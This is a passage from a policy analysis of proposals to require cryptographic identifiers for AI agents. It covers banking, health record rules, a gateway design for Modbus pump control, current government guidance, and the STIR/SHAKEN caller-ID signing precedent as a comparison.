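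The card schemes also leave much of a bank exposed. Visa limited its first specifications to its own network. A program that tries stolen passwords on a bank's login page doesn't need to register as a shopping agent, and a bank transfer doesn't go through a card network. Mastercard has launched a product that helps banks and merchants assess transactions by any AI agent, which suggests it doesn't expect every agent to join Agent Pay.

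### Health: one number for each user

US rules on the security of electronic health records (45 CFR 164.312) already require organisations to "Assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity." Mittelsteadt and colleagues think regulators would need to extend this rule only slightly to require separate identifiers for agents. The section's wording gives this view some support, because its general standard on access control covers "software programs" as well as people.

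The change would be small for a hospital's agent that logs in to an insurer's system. LLMutual would give Agent85CTQ its own account instead of letting it use Angela Smith's, and LLMutual's logs would then show whether the agent or Smith had opened a record. This would still be an improvement at organisations whose agents share an API key or use employees' logins.

However, the result would be an account number rather than an agent identifier in Mittelsteadt and colleagues' sense. LLMutual might call the agent U-20417 while another insurer called it 88-C. Neither number would identify the operator or carry a signature, and the insurers could not use the numbers to match their records. A regulator would have to add a lasting identifier, a way to verify it and a way to check its status, which is much more than a slight extension.

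The rule fits patients' own agents even less well. It binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it can't require patients to use agents that sign their requests. US patients also have a right to see their records, and separate rules limit how far healthcare providers can interfere with access to electronic health information. Those rules make an exception for security measures, but only if the measure addresses a specific risk and the provider applies it consistently. A hospital that turned away every unsigned agent would have to explain why a milder measure, such as an extra login check, was not enough.

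### Power and water: commands with no room for a name

A power or water company typically has an office network for bills and email, and operational technology that controls pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An agent that asks the company's website about a bill raises the same issues as an agent at a bank. There is a new issue when an agent changes a pump's speed, because the command that reaches the pump may have no field for an identifier.

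Modbus, a control protocol from 1979 that is still in wide use, shows why. Suppose a program tells a pump controller to run at 1,000 revolutions per minute. Over an ordinary network, the whole Modbus message can be just 12 bytes long:

| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 00 01 | Transaction number, which the reply repeats |
| 00 00 | Protocol, always zero for Modbus |
| 00 06 | Six more bytes follow |
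| 11 | Device 17 |
| 06 | Write one value |
| 00 04 | Register 4, which holds the pump speed in this example |
| 03 E8 | The value 1,000 |

A simple Modbus command names the device that should act but not the sender, and the controller normally obeys any machine that can reach it. An Ed25519 signature would add 64 bytes, more than five times the length of the command. A newer version of Modbus uses encryption and certificates, but industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, and much of it supports only the old version.

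AI agents usually work through web requests, which such a controller can't read. Companies also try to keep controllers away from the internet and the office network. An agent will therefore normally reach a pump through a gateway, a program that accepts web requests on one side and sends Modbus commands on the other. The identifier check belongs in this gateway, which could work as follows:

1. It verifies the agent's signature and the credential's status.
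2. It looks up whether this agent may change this pump's speed, and whether 1,000 is within the safe range.
3. It sends the Modbus command.
4. It records the agent's identifier, the time and the transaction number.

An investigator could then trace a change in pump speed back to an agent. The record needs to include the time because the transaction number has only 65,536 possible values and soon repeats. But the command would still reach the controller with only the gateway identifiable as its sender. An attacker who got onto the control network some other way could send the same 12 bytes without an agent identifier.

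Some power companies already have a suitable place to check agent identifiers. North America's mandatory security standards for the main power grid require people who connect remotely to important control systems to go through an intermediate machine. But the standards define interactive remote access as access by a person and treat traffic between systems separately, so regulators would have to decide which rules apply to an AI agent that logs in and works as an engineer would.

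Refusing a command that can't be verified can be dangerous in critical infrastructure. Suppose an agent manages the pump that fills a reservoir with room for another 60 cubic metres. The pump brings in 300 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 180, so the reservoir will overflow in half an hour. The agent sends a signed command to slow the pump, but the gateway can't verify it because the operator's key directory is offline and the gateway has no copy of the key. The reservoir will overflow if the gateway drops the command, but an attacker can exploit the outage if the gateway accepts unverified commands.

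The water company should design the system so that neither allowing nor blocking an unverified command is dangerous. A level switch beside the reservoir can stop the pump without a command from the agent, and the gateway can pass unverified commands to a human operator. The company could also begin with agents that only read measurements from a copy of the data. Checking their identifiers would produce the records that defenders want, and a failed check would not affect the pump.

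### What governments have published

The most relevant government project is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents. They planned to focus on agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control, and left "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the initial effort. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want identifiers in large part for these external agents.

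The project has since moved towards consumer agents as well. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. These drew on more than 600 responses to the February paper, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the principles, each agent has a separate identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is temporary and revocable, and it can't alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten principles.

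The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and mentions a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The final product will be a practice guide, with worked examples from NIST's laboratory, that shows organisations how to identify agents but does not require them to do so.

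Security agencies have given more direct advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA and other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption* recommends that each agent have a cryptographic identity with its own keys. It also advises organisations to keep a trusted registry, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key not listed.

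This seems similar to the identifier proposal, but the agencies wrote it for organisations that build, sell or run agents. A hospital can list all its own agents and safely refuse the rest, but it can't list every agent its patients might send. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which for now would rule out having one control a pump.

US agencies did not rely on identifiers when attacks by AI agents increased in the autumn. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists urgent measures such as taking systems off the internet, installing updates, strengthening logins and separating networks, but not agent identifiers. This omission is reasonable because the alert concerns attackers who run their own tools. In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency had also published ten practices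 for handling rogue-agent incidents, but *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes these as voluntary too.

Binding laws address problems related to agent identifiers. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no US federal law on AI identity. For the EU, they list Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty doesn't cover an agent's request to an API, because the request goes to a server rather than a person. The EU's NIS2 directive requires essential services to control access to their systems, and the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations require appropriate security measures, but neither requires identifiers for AI agents that connect to those systems.

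China requires labels on AI-generated content, which would cover a synthetic video but not an agent's request for a bank balance. Otsuka and colleagues also list draft Chinese rules that would prohibit using virtual humans to get past authentication. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, after its cyber agency listed identity spoofing as a threat to them.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Must an outside agent identify itself to a service? |
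|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity project | No | No |
| Joint guidance from six security agencies | No | No, it concerns an organisation's own agents |
| US rule on unique user identification in health | Yes | Only through an account that the organisation assigns |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No, the duty is to inform people |
| EU NIS2 directive and UK security regulations | Yes | No, though a service may choose to require it |
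| China's content labelling measures | Yes | No |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | No | No |

None of these measures imposes the requirement that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose. Guidance can still become binding if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer writes it into its own terms. For example, an insurer could require signed requests in its contracts with hospitals long before any law did.

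### A precedent: signed telephone calls

The US has already tried a mandate of this kind for telephone calls. Scammers could make any number appear on a recipient's screen, so a call from overseas might seem to come from a local hospital. A 2019 law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make phone companies authenticate caller ID. Large companies had to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and most smaller ones had until June 2023.

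The caller's phone company signs a short record that contains both phone numbers, the time and an attestation level. The recipient's company fetches the signer's certificate and checks the signature. The three levels have rough equivalents for agents:

| Level | What the phone company vouches for | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer, who has the right to use this number | The operator knows the user and has verified the user's authority |
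| B, partial | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use this number | The operator knows the user but has not verified the user's authority |
| C, gateway | It knows only where the call entered its network | A cloud company knows only that the request left its machines |

TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, found in 2024 that only around 40% of the calls in its data still carried a signature when they arrived. A major reason is that older telephone networks have no field for the signature, just as Modbus has none, so a signed call can lose its signature on the way. If calls pass between companies twice and each connection preserves 70% of signatures, only 49% arrive. The rules exempted these older networks while the industry looked for a solution, and in April 2025 the FCC proposed to require one.

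Many unwanted calls arrive signed. No count covers the whole country, because each company that analyses calls sees only part of the traffic and uses its own definition of a robocall. But analysts have found signed robocalls at all three levels, so even a level A signature does not show that the caller is honest.

In a well-known case from January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a local Democratic politician. According to the FCC, Lingo Telecom had signed nearly 4,000 of the calls at level A, relying on its customer's assurances about the number. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million. The signatures did not protect the voters, but they recorded which company had vouched for the calls.

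Evidence about the signatures' overall effect is mixed. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, though these figures include wanted calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Call blocking and prosecutions changed over the same years, so neither trend isolates the signatures' effect.

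The precedent suggests that a mandate for agent identifiers can produce many signatures within a few years but may still leave large gaps, and that operators will sometimes vouch for users they haven't checked. With 40% coverage, defenders could still get useful records, but a missing identifier would not be suspicious.

### Where the comparison fails

Web requests should lose their signatures less often than phone calls do. A call may pass through several phone companies, any of which can drop the signature. An agent's signed request usually travels over an encrypted connection to the service, or to a company that filters the service's traffic, so fewer parties can remove or damage the signature. Old equipment causes problems mainly behind the gateway, after the signature has been checked.

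In other respects, agents are harder to regulate than phone companies. US phone companies have to register with the FCC, which can remove a company that breaks the rules and order others to stop accepting its calls. It removed more than 1,200 companies in August 2025. No authority has similar power over everyone who runs an AI agent, and an operator that one registry expels can sign its traffic from a new domain.

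The FCC also wants phone companies to sign all calls, so any unsigned call would be missing a signature it should have. On the web, only agents would have to sign, so an unsigned request could simply come from a person.

A mandate for claims traffic would avoid several of these problems, because US health security rules already bind both the hospital and the insurer. Regulators could require hospitals to sign their agents' requests and insurers to check the signatures. If insurers did not refuse unsigned requests during the first year, hospitals would have time to replace or register old billing programs. Premise 1 is most plausible for this kind of traffic. Regulators could also require hospitals to accept and check identifiers from patients' own agents, but a few large AI companies would still mostly determine whether those agents carried any.
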